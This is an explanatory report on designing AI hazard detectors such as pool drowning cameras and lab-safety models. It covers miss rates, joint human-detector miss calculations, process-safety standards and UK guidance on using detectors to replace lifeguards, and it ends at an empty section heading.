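# Designing AI hazard detectors whose missed detections can kill people

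## What hazard detectors do and how they fail

A hazard detector is an AI system that monitors a place, a machine or a person for danger and alerts someone or acts when it finds any. Pool cameras are meant to detect swimmers lying still underwater, drilling-rig cameras to detect workers in the path of heavy equipment, and car sensors to detect people in front of the car. Pool operators want detectors both to add a layer of protection and to run with fewer lifeguards, according to the Water Incident Research Hub's guide *What is assistive lifeguard technology?* (2022). But detectors miss hazards, and because a detector is silent both when it misses a drowning and when everybody in the pool is fine, people may take its silence as a sign of safety.

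Detectors differ in who or what receives the result. Some warn the person in danger, as when a driver hears a tone because something has stepped into the road. Others alert a supervisor, who has to interpret the alert and go to help. Pool systems work this way because an unconscious swimmer can't respond to a warning. In automated driving, the vehicle itself brakes or steers in response to the detector's output. This saves the seconds a human would need and removes the risk that someone ignores the alert, but there may be nobody to notice a hazard the detector missed. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) therefore treats avoiding misses as the main objective for such systems. It adds that missing a pedestrian in a distant crowd matters less than missing one directly in front of the car.

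### From camera to rescue

In a system that alerts a supervisor, a sensor records the scene, and a model scores how strongly the scene resembles a hazard. If the score passes the alarm threshold, the system sends an alert. The supervisor then has to notice the alert, believe it, find the right spot and act.

Detecting people in an image is often easier than interpreting what is happening to them. JPT's *AI Eyes on the Rig*, a trade article on oilfield cameras, calls detection mature and attributes most misses and false alarms to the next step, in which software determines whether a worker is inside a forbidden zone or a load is moving. Similarly, a pool camera system can detect that a swimmer has been still or submerged for a long time, but according to WIRH, it cannot determine whether the person is drowning, so a human has to make that judgment.

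A miss can arise anywhere along this chain.

The hazard may be **out of view**, blocked by other swimmers or obscured by the water. *From the Bottom Up*, in Aquatics International, recounts that a team filming child manikins on pool bottoms from lifeguards' chairs in 2005 was amazed by the effect of even slight surface movement. In *GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026), three systems that count people crossing a line in crowded video recovered 98 to 99% of crossings by clearly visible people, but only 39 to 47% of crossings by people who were mostly hidden. Those systems weren't looking for hazards, but people can block a pool camera's view in the same way.

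A detector may **not recognise** a hazard that is in plain view. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, examined two object detectors, now old, to find which component had lost each object. Detectors of this type propose boxes that might contain something, adjust the edges of each box, classify the contents and then discard duplicates. They miss an object if no box covers it, if the adjustment shifts the box off it, if the classifier labels it as background or as some other object, or if a badly placed box with a higher score displaces the good one. On a standard set of photographs, the classifier caused 77.5% of one detector's misses and 94% of the other's, most often by labelling a correctly boxed object as background. The mix of errors changed with the setting. Objects at unusual angles tended to be assigned to the wrong class, while in footage from underground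 robots nearly all the missed objects were labelled as background. A developer therefore cannot tell from a benchmark how a detector will fail at a particular pool.

The model may respond to the hazard but **score it too low**. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran a widely used detector on 2,693 photographs containing people. With the threshold at 0.5, it found 64.3% of them. A lower threshold would catch some of the rest but produce more false alarms. The figure doesn't predict how well an installed system would perform, because detecting people in varied photographs is a different task from monitoring one pool with a fixed camera.

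The alert may come **too late**. The time to harm, from the start of a hazard until nobody can prevent injury, is short in water. A struggling swimmer may slip under within 20 to 60 seconds, and a child within 20 to 30, according to 1974 research cited in *The effect of lifeguard experience upon the detection of drowning victims* (Laxton and Crundall, 2017). Some pool systems sound only after a swimmer has stayed under too long. Waiting avoids an alarm every time a child dives for a toy, but it uses up time the rescuer needs. An alert that arrives after the time to harm has run out is a miss, even if the system's log shows a correct detection.

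Finally, someone may receive the alert in time and **ignore it**. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set the thresholds of safety alarms very low to avoid misses, so most alarms are false and operators come to distrust them. The strength of this "cry wolf" effect is unclear. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored the warning sounds once the experiment included false alarms as well as misses, whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. But in some other simulator studies, drivers heeded warnings about equally across different false-alarm rates.

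### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector processes 10,000 short stretches of video, and 10 of them contain a real hazard. These counts are invented.

| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| No hazard | 100 (false alarms) | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

A miss is a hazard that the detector does not flag in time, and a false alarm is an alert when there is no hazard. Sensitivity is the share of hazards that the detector flags in time, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The base rate is how often hazards occur, here in one stretch in a thousand. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that correspond to a hazard, here 8 of 108, or about 7%.

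That 7% is low because hazards are rare, even though the detector sounds on only 1% of the harmless stretches. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which the better of two warning systems flagged 87% of defective items and 13% of sound ones. Since 40% of the items were defective, 82% of its alerts were true. If only one item in a thousand were defective, about one in 150 of its alerts would be true.

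A low base rate has the opposite effect on silence, making it almost always correct. In the table, 9,890 of the 9,892 silent stretches are safe, so silence is correct 99.98% of the time, even though the detector misses one hazard in five. With its power cut, the detector would always be silent and would still be correct 99.9% of the time. Staff therefore learn almost nothing about a detector's sensitivity from its everyday silence.

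In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is how readily people act when a detector alerts, from reliance, which is how far they stop checking for themselves when it is silent. A lifeguard shows compliance by stopping other work immediately when an alarm sounds, and reliance by turning to other work while the detector is silent. Reliance is reasonable up to a point, beyond which it becomes complacency. The distinction came out of an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which students judged a visual signal with the help of a simple warning indicator. They adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were, and kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment.

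How people respond to an alarm and how they respond to its silence are somewhat independent, and different errors affect each. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016), a review of research on how people use automation, concludes that false alarms reduce compliance, while people who often see a system fail to sound begin to check more for themselves. But they can make that second correction only if they see the misses, and they usually don't.

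A false alarm is easy to notice. The lifeguard looks, finds nobody in trouble, and may well complain to the manager. Poseidon, a camera-based drowning detector, drew press attention in 2005 for sounding at the shadows of birds and clouds, according to a lifeguard trainer's article, Water Safety Guy's *Lifeguard Red-Shirt Drills Can Give False Results*. A miss prompts no such complaint, and if the casualty recovers unaided or a friend pulls them out, it may never be discovered. Writing about crowd counts, He and colleagues note that a missing report leaves no entry for anyone to inspect, and Zimmermann and colleagues use the term "silent failures" for empty results from a picture with people in it. Staff will naturally press for fewer false alarms, but the easiest way to reduce them, raising the alarm threshold, causes more misses, which staff cannot see.

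### An example pool

A public pool with a camera-based detector shows how slowly misses come to light. Its figures are assumptions, not measurements:

- one life-threatening submersion in five years
- 350 open days a year
- a lifeguard who, working alone, catches 60% of such submersions in time
- a detector that flags 80% of them in time

The pool therefore has one such submersion in 1,750 open days, and the detector misses one every 25 years on average. If submersions occur at random, the chance of ten years without a miss is about two in three. A detector that flagged only half of all submersions would still have a better than one-in-three chance of the same record, so the manager could not reliably tell the two detectors apart by waiting ten years.

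### What lifeguards catch unaided

People do drown in front of lifeguards, so the assumption that a lifeguard alone misses four submersions in ten may be less harsh than it looks. *Drownings in Pools with Lifeguards on Duty* (Bella, 2019) reports that two doctors at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found 140 such deaths in American pools between 2000 and 2008. The doctors thought the true number was higher because they had worked from media reports.

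Many lifeguards learn the 10:20 rule, under which they should scan their whole zone within 10 seconds and be able to reach a swimmer in its furthest part within another 20. A lifeguard following it makes 360 scans in an uneventful hour. In *An Investigation of the 10:20 Protection Rule for Detecting Aquatic Hazards*, Smith, Obine and colleagues (2025) report that Britain's Health and Safety Executive has described the rule as internationally recognised practice, and that the Royal Life Saving Society UK taught it in a dedicated section of its pool lifeguard manual until July 2023. The researchers could find no peer-reviewed study supporting it.

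Lifeguards find scanning difficult because drowning resembles swimming. An active drowning victim struggles upright, often silently, and can look like a child playing. A passive victim is unconscious and may look like a swimmer floating face down for fun. Laxton and Crundall point out that lifeguards also have to look for rule-breaking, which is far more common than drowning, and that dealing with it interrupts the scan.

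Lifeguards take longer to scan a pool than the ten seconds the rule allows. WIRH's *A short history of the 10:20 protection standard* (2021) reports an average scan of 22 seconds across 15,737 lifeguard observations at two US facilities, with 42% finished in under 15 seconds. Smith and colleagues fitted 25 working lifeguards with eye trackers and showed them two 30-minute films of a busy pool, once telling them to follow the rule and once letting them scan as they liked. None of them kept up the ten-second scan. They looked at all three thirds of the pool in only 42% of the ten-second periods when told to follow the rule, against 37% when scanning freely. They spotted 53% of the hazards in the first case and 50% in the second, a difference well within chance. These are not drowning-detection rates, because most of the hazards were things like unsafe diving or hanging on a lane rope, and each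 film had only two acted drownings. The Royal Life Saving Society UK paid for the study and employs two of the researchers.

In the best-known test, in the summer of 2001, Brener and Oostman's testers put a manikin under water at about 90 US pools without the lifeguards' knowledge and timed how long the lifeguards took to notice it. According to WIRH, in 511 trials, 91% of the manikins were still unnoticed after 10 seconds, 57% after 30 seconds, 41% after a minute and 13% after three minutes. The average time to detection was 1 minute 14 seconds.

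These numbers call for caution because the study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and Brener worked for Poseidon Technologies, which sold drowning detectors. Water Safety Guy also objects that a lifeguard looking for real trouble may disregard a manikin because it is not a swimmer, so a slow response does not prove poor watching. That could explain some of the delay, but it seems unlikely to explain why 13% of the manikins lay unnoticed for three minutes. Lifeguards found 59% of the manikins within a minute, close to the 60% assumed for the example pool, though whether a minute is soon enough depends on the swimmer.

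Video studies give higher but very uneven rates. Laxton and Crundall showed 30 lifeguards and 30 other people short clips of three, six or nine swimmers. In some clips, a trained volunteer acted out a drowning lasting about 11 seconds. Lifeguards caught 94.8% of the drownings and the others caught 81.6%, but lifeguards also responded to about a fifth of the clips with no drowning. Rates are lower on harder material. WIRH's *Drowning Detection and Lifeguard Performance* (2023) lists a 2021 study that used footage from wave pools, which tend to be crowded, where lifeguards caught 77% and non-lifeguards 64%. It also lists a 2022 study in which lifeguards caught 67% and non-lifeguards 36% on one task. In a 2020 study, the two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly, though lifeguards were faster.

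The lowest detection rates come from an animated beach scene with 63 swimmers, one of whom vanished within five seconds and without a struggle. The 69 lifeguards who took part detected an average of 29% of disappearances when they had information such as the position of a rip current, and 16% when they had none. In one analysis of the final seconds, five of the 12 lifeguards looking at the right part of the screen still did not notice. Laxton and Crundall, who report these results, think the sudden disappearance is unrealistic, but the results do show that a lifeguard can look at a victim without detecting them.

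Lifeguards probably miss fewer hazards in clips like Laxton and Crundall's than they would if hazards were as rare as they are at a real pool. Two thirds of the clips contained a drowning, whereas the lifeguard at the example pool is looking for something that happens once in 1,750 days. Laxton and Crundall cite a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the trials, and 30% when they appeared in one trial in a hundred.

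## Working out how many misses are tolerable

A detector that misses one hazard in five may be good enough at one pool and dangerous at another. The expected number of deaths depends on the hazards and the people on duty as well as the detector:

deaths per year = hazards per year × joint miss rate × chance of death

The joint miss rate is the share of hazards that neither the detector nor the people on duty deal with in time. The chance of death is the chance that such a hazard kills someone.

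The example pool has 0.2 life-threatening submersions a year, and a lifeguard working alone misses 40% of them. Suppose that half of the missed swimmers die (another invented figure) and the others survive because a friend pulls them out or resuscitation works. The pool then has 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04 deaths a year, or one every 25 years. To find out how many misses are tolerable, the pool's manager has to choose a tolerable frequency of deaths and work backwards.

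### Choosing a tolerable frequency of deaths

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It regards some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and others as so small that it would not usually ask for more precautions. People will tolerate the risks in between in return for some benefit, provided that whoever creates them keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. HSE puts the upper boundary at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, and at 1 in 1,000 for workers. The lower boundary for the public is 1 in a million. HSE calls these figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks.

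The boundaries apply to one person's risk, so the manager has to divide the pool's yearly deaths by the number of swimmers. If 4,000 people use the pool equally, 0.04 deaths a year gives each of them a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is inside the tolerable region. But an average can hide a group at much higher risk. If half of the deaths occur among 400 young children, each child's risk is 1 in 20,000.

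Public reaction may matter more than either figure. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for adventure activities, even though the historic risk of death was low. HSE suggests that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that run such activities for the young, and the same probably applies to a pool full of children.

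Industrial safety targets can look far stricter. The Process Safety Leadership Group wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* after an overfilled petrol tank led to an explosion at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005. For an overflow that would kill one person, its risk table treats a frequency between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year as tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. The pool's 0.04 deaths a year is 400 times the top of that range. The comparison is unfair, though, because the table covers one kind of accident at one tank, while the pool's figure covers every life-threatening submersion among thousands of swimmers.

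Somebody has to decide how often a public pool may have a drowning, and be ready to defend the decision, because these figures don't determine it. Suppose the manager of the example pool aims for no more than one death in 100 years. Dividing 0.01 deaths a year by 0.2 submersions a year and by the 0.5 chance of death gives a maximum joint miss rate of 10%.

### Deriving the joint miss rate

Three quantities determine the joint miss rate, M:

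- s, the detector's sensitivity
- c, the chance that people deal in time with a hazard the detector has flagged
- r, the chance that people catch a hazard in time when the detector is silent

Imagine 100 submersions at the pool. With s = 0.8, the detector flags 80 and stays silent on 20. If c = 0.95, the lifeguard fails to deal with 4 of the 80 in time. If r = 0.6, the lifeguard catches 12 of the other 20 and misses 8. That makes 12 misses in all, so M is 12%. In general:

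M = s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − r)

The first term covers hazards that the detector flagged and nobody dealt with in time. The second covers hazards that both the detector and the people missed. Changing c and r gives very different results with the same detector:

| Situation at the pool | s | c | r | M | One death every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeguard alone | – | – | – | 40% | 25 years |
| Lifeguard watches as carefully as before | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 12% | 83 years |
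| Lifeguard catches nothing the detector misses | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 24% | 42 years |
| Lifeguard watches less and often fails to act on alerts | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 46% | 22 years |

With c = 0.6 and r = 0.3, the pool is more dangerous than it was without the detector. A lifeguard can distrust the alarms and still trust the detector's silence, because frequent false alarms can lower c, while staff seldom see the misses that would prompt them to watch more closely. Experiments discussed later in the report examine how far r falls in practice.

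The detector helps only if sc + (1 − s)r, the share of hazards that someone deals with in time, exceeds the share people catch without it. At the pool, sc is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, which is more than the lifeguard's unaided 0.6. As long as c stays at 0.95, the detector reduces deaths even if the lifeguard responds only to its alarms, though deaths would be twice as frequent as if the lifeguard also kept watching. Where people are already good at finding hazards, sc may be lower than their unaided rate, and whether the detector helps then depends on r.

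### From a target to a required sensitivity

Rearranging the formula gives the sensitivity needed to meet a target M, provided that c is greater than r:

s = (1 − r − M) / (c − r)

For the pool's 10% target, the detector's own tolerable miss rate depends heavily on the lifeguard:

| c | r | Sensitivity needed | Tolerable miss rate for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 92% | 8% |
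| 0.95 | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.85 | 0.6 | Over 100% | None |

When c is 0.85, even a perfect detector cannot meet the target, because people fail to deal with 15% of the hazards it flags. A manager should then improve the response to alarms before paying for a better model.

The example detector, with a sensitivity of 80%, falls short of the target even when the lifeguard watches as carefully as before. The manager could look for a detector with a sensitivity of 86%, or keep the existing detector and bring M down to 10% by raising c from 0.95 to 0.975. Raising c this much would require halving the number of flagged swimmers whom nobody reaches in time, perhaps by making alarms easier to locate or by moving the lifeguard's chair.

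All these results scale with the assumed number of hazards. If the pool really has one life-threatening submersion every two and a half years, the same target of one death in 100 years requires a joint miss rate of 5%. With c at 0.95, the detector would have to be perfect. The manager should therefore repeat the calculation with pessimistic inputs before relying on the result.

### The dispute over LabSafety Bench

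A disagreement about AI in laboratories depends on the difference between a detector's own miss rate and the joint miss rate. Zhou and colleagues built LabSafety Bench to test how well language models, including models that interpret images, identify laboratory hazards. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, reports that Zhou and colleagues concluded that current models are unsafe to deploy, particularly for designing experiments and running them autonomously, because they do not surpass 70% on hazard identification.

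Radpour objects that this treats the model as if it worked alone. When a researcher is also looking for hazards, a hazard goes unnoticed only if both miss it. If the researcher catches 80% of hazards and the model 70%, and their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. A model that catches only 60% would still reduce the share missed from the researcher's 20% to 8%. If a tired researcher on a night shift catches only half of the hazards, the share missed with the 70% model is 15%. The researchers' rates are illustrative.

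The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that the researcher deals with every flagged hazard (c = 1) and still catches 80% of the others (r = 0.8). If c is 0.95, the joint miss rate rises from 6% to 9.5%, which is still less than half of the researcher's unaided 20%. If r also falls to 0.6, the joint miss rate is 15.5%, and at r = 0.45 it reaches 20%, the same as without the model. Below that, the researcher would be safer without the model.

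The tired researcher has more to gain from the model. With c at 0.95, the researcher and model together would miss 33.5% of hazards even if the researcher caught none of the hazards the model missed, compared with 50% without the model. But tiredness may also make people slower to act on alerts. If r is 0, the researcher has to deal with at least 72% of flagged hazards for the model to help.

Radpour accepts that the gain depends on whether people act on alerts, and describes correlated errors as the most dangerous case, such as when people defer uncritically to a wrong output. Even so, Radpour claims that an AI's errors remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention when it only advises, but gives no measurement of that correlation. The paper's best supporting evidence is a medical study in which AI decision support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is good evidence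 that an imperfect system can improve joint performance, but weaker evidence about r, because a doctor has to reach a conclusion about every patient, whereas a person relying on a hazard detector may never look at the hazard it missed.

False alarms can lower c, so they are harder to separate from misses than Radpour implies by calling a false alarm "operational friction" and a miss a catastrophe.

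Over 30% of the researchers surveyed had moderate to high trust in the models' suggestions. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a sign of a dangerous illusion, while Radpour thinks it may be a sensible hedge by people who know they make mistakes. Either could be true of a given researcher, but if trust leads people to check less, it will lower r in both cases.

Radpour is right that a 70% score cannot, by itself, show that a system is unsafe as a second check. But the 6% figure is a best case, and the argument does not apply where the model works without a person checking. *LabShield* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents developing from laboratory assistants into operators of "self-driving" laboratories. With no person checking, r is zero, and a model that catches 70% of hazards leaves at least 30% unaddressed. Zhou and colleagues' warning about autonomous experiments is therefore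 reasonable, but a 70% pass mark would be no better a guide there, because a laboratory that handles explosives needs a lower miss rate than one where the worst likely accident is a broken beaker.

### Hazards that are hard for both

The value of r can be low even if researchers are as careful as they were without the model. Suppose the hazards the laboratory model misses are also the ones people find difficult. Working alone, a researcher catches 95% of the hazards the model would flag but only 45% of those it would miss. Overall, the researcher catches 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45, or 80%, as in Radpour's example. If c is 0.95, adding the model gains nothing, because the researcher would have dealt with the hazards it flags just as often without it, and it misses the difficult ones.

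Crowding could have a similar effect at the pool. Suppose half of all submersions happen when the pool is quiet and half when it is busy, and that other swimmers block both the camera's and the lifeguard's view. The lifeguard watches as carefully as before, and c is 0.95 throughout.

| | Quiet pool | Busy pool | All submersions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's sensitivity | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Share the lifeguard catches unaided | 80% | 40% | 60% |
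| Joint miss rate | 6% | 24% | 15% |

The detector and the lifeguard each perform as well on average as in the earlier calculation, but together they miss 15% of submersions instead of 12%, because most of the detector's misses now happen in the busy pool, where the lifeguard is least likely to catch them. Across both conditions, the lifeguard catches only 45% of the submersions that the detector misses, even though the lifeguard has not become complacent.

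A detector with a lower average sensitivity may therefore be the better purchase if it finds the hazards that people overlook. For example, an underwater camera can avoid the surface glare that hides a swimmer from the lifeguard's chair, while an overhead camera may be affected by the same glare. For each staged hazard, a tester has to record both whether the detector caught it and whether the lifeguard did, because two separate averages don't show how often both miss the same hazard. Radpour also wants benchmarks to measure joint detection and the correlation between errors.

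### How process safety counts protection layers

Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots have long had to decide how much protection an alarm and a person provide together, and many use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often something will start to go wrong, then multiply by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. They compare the resulting accident frequency with a target. If a tank would overfill once in ten years without safeguards, two independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten reduce the expected frequency to once in 1,000 years.

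IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades automatic safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), as does IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries. For functions that operate only occasionally, SIL 1 means a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4. The level applies to the whole function, from the sensor to the valve or pump that makes the plant safe, so a good sensor alone is not enough to meet it.

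Multiplying the probabilities works only if the safeguards fail independently. A common-cause failure disables several at once, as when a power cut stops two alarms. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands may then fail together far more often than once in a million. Engineers try to prevent this by using different kinds of equipment and keeping them physically apart. Crowding at the pool is also a common cause, because it can make both the camera and the lifeguard miss someone even though neither has broken down.

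*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* counts a safeguard as a protection layer only if it is effective, independent of the other layers and of whatever started the accident, and auditable. To be effective, it must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm on a tank is not a full layer on its own, because somebody still has to respond and have a way to stop the flow.

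*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) is a talk by an engineer at HSE's laboratory. In it, Chambers reports that HSE refuses to credit an operator as an independent layer of protection if the operator relies on the same sensor and alarm display as the normal control system, uses shut-off equipment that belongs to another layer, or has other demands on their time.

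By these rules, the pool detector and a lifeguard who both scans the water and answers the alarms would count as one layer. Treating them as two understates the failure rate. The lifeguard alone fails on 40% of submersions, and the detector and the response to it fail on 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 24%. Multiplying these rates gives 9.6%, just inside the manager's 10% target, but the joint formula gives 12%. Multiplying is wrong because it assumes the lifeguard has a fresh chance to catch the 4 submersions in 100 that the detector flagged and the lifeguard failed to deal with. When crowding affects both the detector and the lifeguard, the true figure is 15%.

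Similarly, under the fuel-storage guidance, software that reminds an operator when a tank is nearly full cannot count as a separate layer, because it depends on the person who already has to stop the transfer. It may still improve the estimate of that person's reliability. The guidance also tells analysts to look for operators who have come to depend on such aids to know when to act; for those operators, r in the formula has fallen.

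Even a properly independent alarm can be credited with only a limited reduction in risk. Where an alarm comes through a plant's ordinary control system, the guidance follows IEC 61511 and allows a claim of at most a tenfold reduction for the alarm and the operator's response together. For any larger claim, EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from an engineering users' association, requires SIL 1 or higher, with a probability of failure below 0.1, counting the operator's action. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains that alarms supporting such claims, called "highly managed alarms", require more administration and documentation than general ones.

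Equipment failures account for part of that allowance. In its example calculations, *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* puts the hardware's contribution to the probability of failure at 0.045 for ordinary control equipment and 0.024 for SIL-rated equipment. With the ordinary equipment, the operator would have to fail on fewer than 6% of demands to keep the total from exceeding 0.1. The example pool's detector and response together fail on 24% of demands, so they reduce risk roughly fourfold.

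Regular testing reduces the hardware's share. Chambers gives the usual approximation for the fraction of time a device is out of action, which is the rate of dangerous, undetected failures multiplied by half the interval between tests, because a fault will on average have lain hidden for half that time. If a pool camera fails unnoticed once in ten years and staff test it annually, it will be out of action about 5% of the time. Monthly tests cut that to about 0.4%, but they don't reduce the misses that occur when a working camera records a swimmer and the model fails to recognise them. A pool manager has to add those misses, which are likely to be far more numerous, to the ones caused by hardware failures.

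A supplier's sensitivity figures may also overstate how well a detector will work on site. The fuel-storage guidance warns that manufacturers may have measured performance in idealised conditions and that equipment may do considerably worse in use. It cites gas detectors as a safeguard that has often proved unreliable, partly because a detector in the wrong place cannot sense the leak. Similarly, a pool camera with a poor view can miss a drowning swimmer.

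Estimates of c and r deserve even more suspicion. Chambers reports that companies often make optimistic claims about human reliability, borrow data from unsuitable settings and rarely analyse the operator's task in detail. Some analysts work only from a desk and misunderstand what the operators do. Chambers adds that attention to the numbers can distract engineers from finding ways to prevent the errors. At the pool, watching a lifeguard respond to staged alarms on a busy afternoon would give a better estimate of c than borrowing a figure from a control room, and might show why the response is slow.

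## Deciding whether the detector may replace people or other safeguards

A manager who buys a detector can add it to a site's existing safeguards or use it to justify removing one, such as a lifeguard, a machine guard or the person who guides a reversing lorry. A detector that would save lives as an extra safeguard can lead to more deaths if it replaces one of these.

At the example pool, adding the detector to a lifeguard who keeps watching cuts the joint miss rate from 40% to 12%. If the manager then takes the lifeguard off the poolside and has a trained member of staff at reception answer the alarms, nobody is watching when the detector is silent, and the responder has further to run. If they reach only 70% of flagged swimmers in time, the joint miss rate is 44%, slightly worse than the 40% for a lifeguard with no detector. At a hotel pool where nobody was watching before, the same arrangement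 would be a great improvement, because staff would deal with 56% of submersions in time.

Lifeguards also prevent emergencies, for example by sending a weak swimmer back to the shallow end, which a detector can't do. If life-threatening submersions became 50% more common without a lifeguard, the joint miss rate would have to fall from 40% to about 27% to keep deaths at the level of a lifeguard working alone. To achieve that with this detector, the responder would have to reach more than 90% of flagged swimmers in time.

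### What pool standards and guidance allow

ISO 20380 is the international standard for camera-based drowning detectors in public pools, and HSG179 is HSE's guidance on pool safety. According to *Drowning Detection Systems* (2021), a research report from ukactive, the trade body for Britain's gyms and leisure centres, both allow an operator to reduce staffing if a risk assessment shows that swimmers will be as safe as they were under a lifeguard's observation. Yet ISO 20380 also describes the systems as "not designed to reduce lifeguard supervision", so it can be cited on either side of a staffing dispute. A 2019 German guideline is stricter and allows detectors only to support poolside supervision.

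A detector can pass the ISO 20380 test while missing one staged hazard in five, so a certificate of compliance isn't enough to justify replacing people or other safeguards. HSG179 warns operators not to assume that a system can detect every drowning unless the manufacturer guarantees it.

HSG179 is not law. HSE's *Publications on leisure activities* says that operators may take other action, but that those who follow the guidance will normally be doing enough to comply with the law. According to HSE's *Swimming pool safety management*, each operator, not HSE, decides by risk assessment how many lifeguards a pool needs and whether somebody must watch it constantly. If constant watching is not needed, a member of staff trained in pool rescue, resuscitation and first aid must be on call and able to respond immediately whenever the pool is in use.

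Northern Ireland's regulator, HSENI, sets a stricter test. Its *Swimming pool supervision* (2022) advises that constant poolside supervision gives the best assurance of safety, and reserves the alternatives for pools where such supervision is "not reasonably practicable". A pool that has employed lifeguards for years might find it hard to show that it meets this condition.

Four British bodies, including ukactive and the Royal Life Saving Society UK (RLSS UK), publish more detailed guidance for operators who use detectors. The first edition, CIMSPA (2023), covered only pools with lifeguards, but the third, ukactive's *Swimming Pool Supervision Technology* (2025), also covers pools without them. The four bodies do not intend a detector to "eliminate the lifeguard function" where a pool needs lifeguards. The summary of the 2026 edition, ukactive's *Swimming Pool Supervision Technology Guidance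 (Automated Detection)* (2026), describes the technology as supporting lifeguards, not replacing them.

That wording still allows pools to use fewer lifeguards. Under HSG179, staff should be able to see the whole pool, from the surface to the floor, and operators test this by checking for blind spots from each lifeguard's position. The 2025 guidance lets the lifeguard and the detector meet this requirement together. A manager could therefore do without a second lifeguard whose main job was to watch a corner the first couldn't see.

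A camera that covers a corner of a pool may still not detect a swimmer there. When ukactive's researchers tested four systems in 2019, the detectors took more than 30 seconds to find about half of the dummies placed in corners, or missed them entirely. Before removing a second lifeguard, the pool manager should test the detector with simulated drownings in that corner.

The 2025 guidance advises operators of pools without lifeguards to consider who will respond in an emergency, what skills they need and how they will learn of the emergency. CIMSPA's *Non-Lifeguarded Swimming Pools Guidance* (2026), from the professional body for sport and physical activity, estimates that Britain has over 1,200 of these pools, about a third of its non-domestic pools. CIMSPA reports deaths and prosecutions at such pools where precautions were inadequate, but also argues that many pools would close if all of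 them had to have lifeguards. ukactive's *Non-Lifeguarded Swimming Pool Guidance ING02* (2026) lists measures including controlled access, periodic checks and trained emergency responders alongside automated detectors.

### The arguments over cutting staff

Operators hope to save money by employing fewer lifeguards and, according to WIRH, to spend the savings on things such as longer opening hours and larger pools. APSE's *Swimming Pool Technology* (2025), a presentation to local-authority managers, also offers detectors as a way to manage overhead costs and blind spots. It says that pool halls are sometimes very hot, noisy and humid, and that many European airports let staff watch luggage scanners for only 20 to 30 minutes at a time.

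People who watch for hazards get tired. This is a good reason to add a detector but a weaker reason to remove the people, because there are other ways to deal with tiredness, such as regular breaks. Of more than 6,000 lifeguards who answered ukactive's survey, 93% said regular breaks made the job easier. Cutting the number of lifeguards may make breaks harder to arrange.

Critics point out that a detector can neither prevent emergencies nor pull anyone out of the water. ntv's *Freibäder nutzen KI als "zusätzliches Auge"* (2026), a German news report on outdoor pools that use AI as an "additional eye", similarly notes that AI cannot resuscitate people, calm them or take responsibility. The supplier of *Poolview Plus* offers to send alerts to staff radios at pools without constant supervision, but warns that relying on the fully automatic mode may delay a critical intervention. When Hong Kong's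 government announced plans for AI drowning detection in October 2026, officials presented it as help for lifeguards, according to the Information Services Department's *康文署擬推AI防遇溺系統* (2026).

Another objection is that staff may come to depend on the detector without anyone having decided that they should. About one in six of the 540 surveyed lifeguards who had worked with a detector said they concentrated less because of it. Since few people like to admit this, the true share may be higher. One lifeguard had not realised how much the team relied on the system until it broke for two weeks and the pool needed more lifeguards on every shift. The detector had been doing some of the lifeguards' work, even if it was officially an extra layer.

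An outage matters far more once the detector has replaced staff. The 2025 guidance tells operators to plan for a detector failure if they want to keep the pool open. A manager who has cut staff needs either people who can come immediately to cover an outage or a rule that everyone leaves the water when one occurs.

There is little evidence for replacing lifeguards with detectors. Most reports of rescues come from manufacturers, and ukactive notes that it is hard to tell whether the lifeguards on duty would have saved the same swimmers without the detector. Such reports support having a detector, but they don't show that a pool with a detector and fewer lifeguards is as safe as before, which the risk assessment must establish.

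### Why functional-safety standards fit learned models poorly

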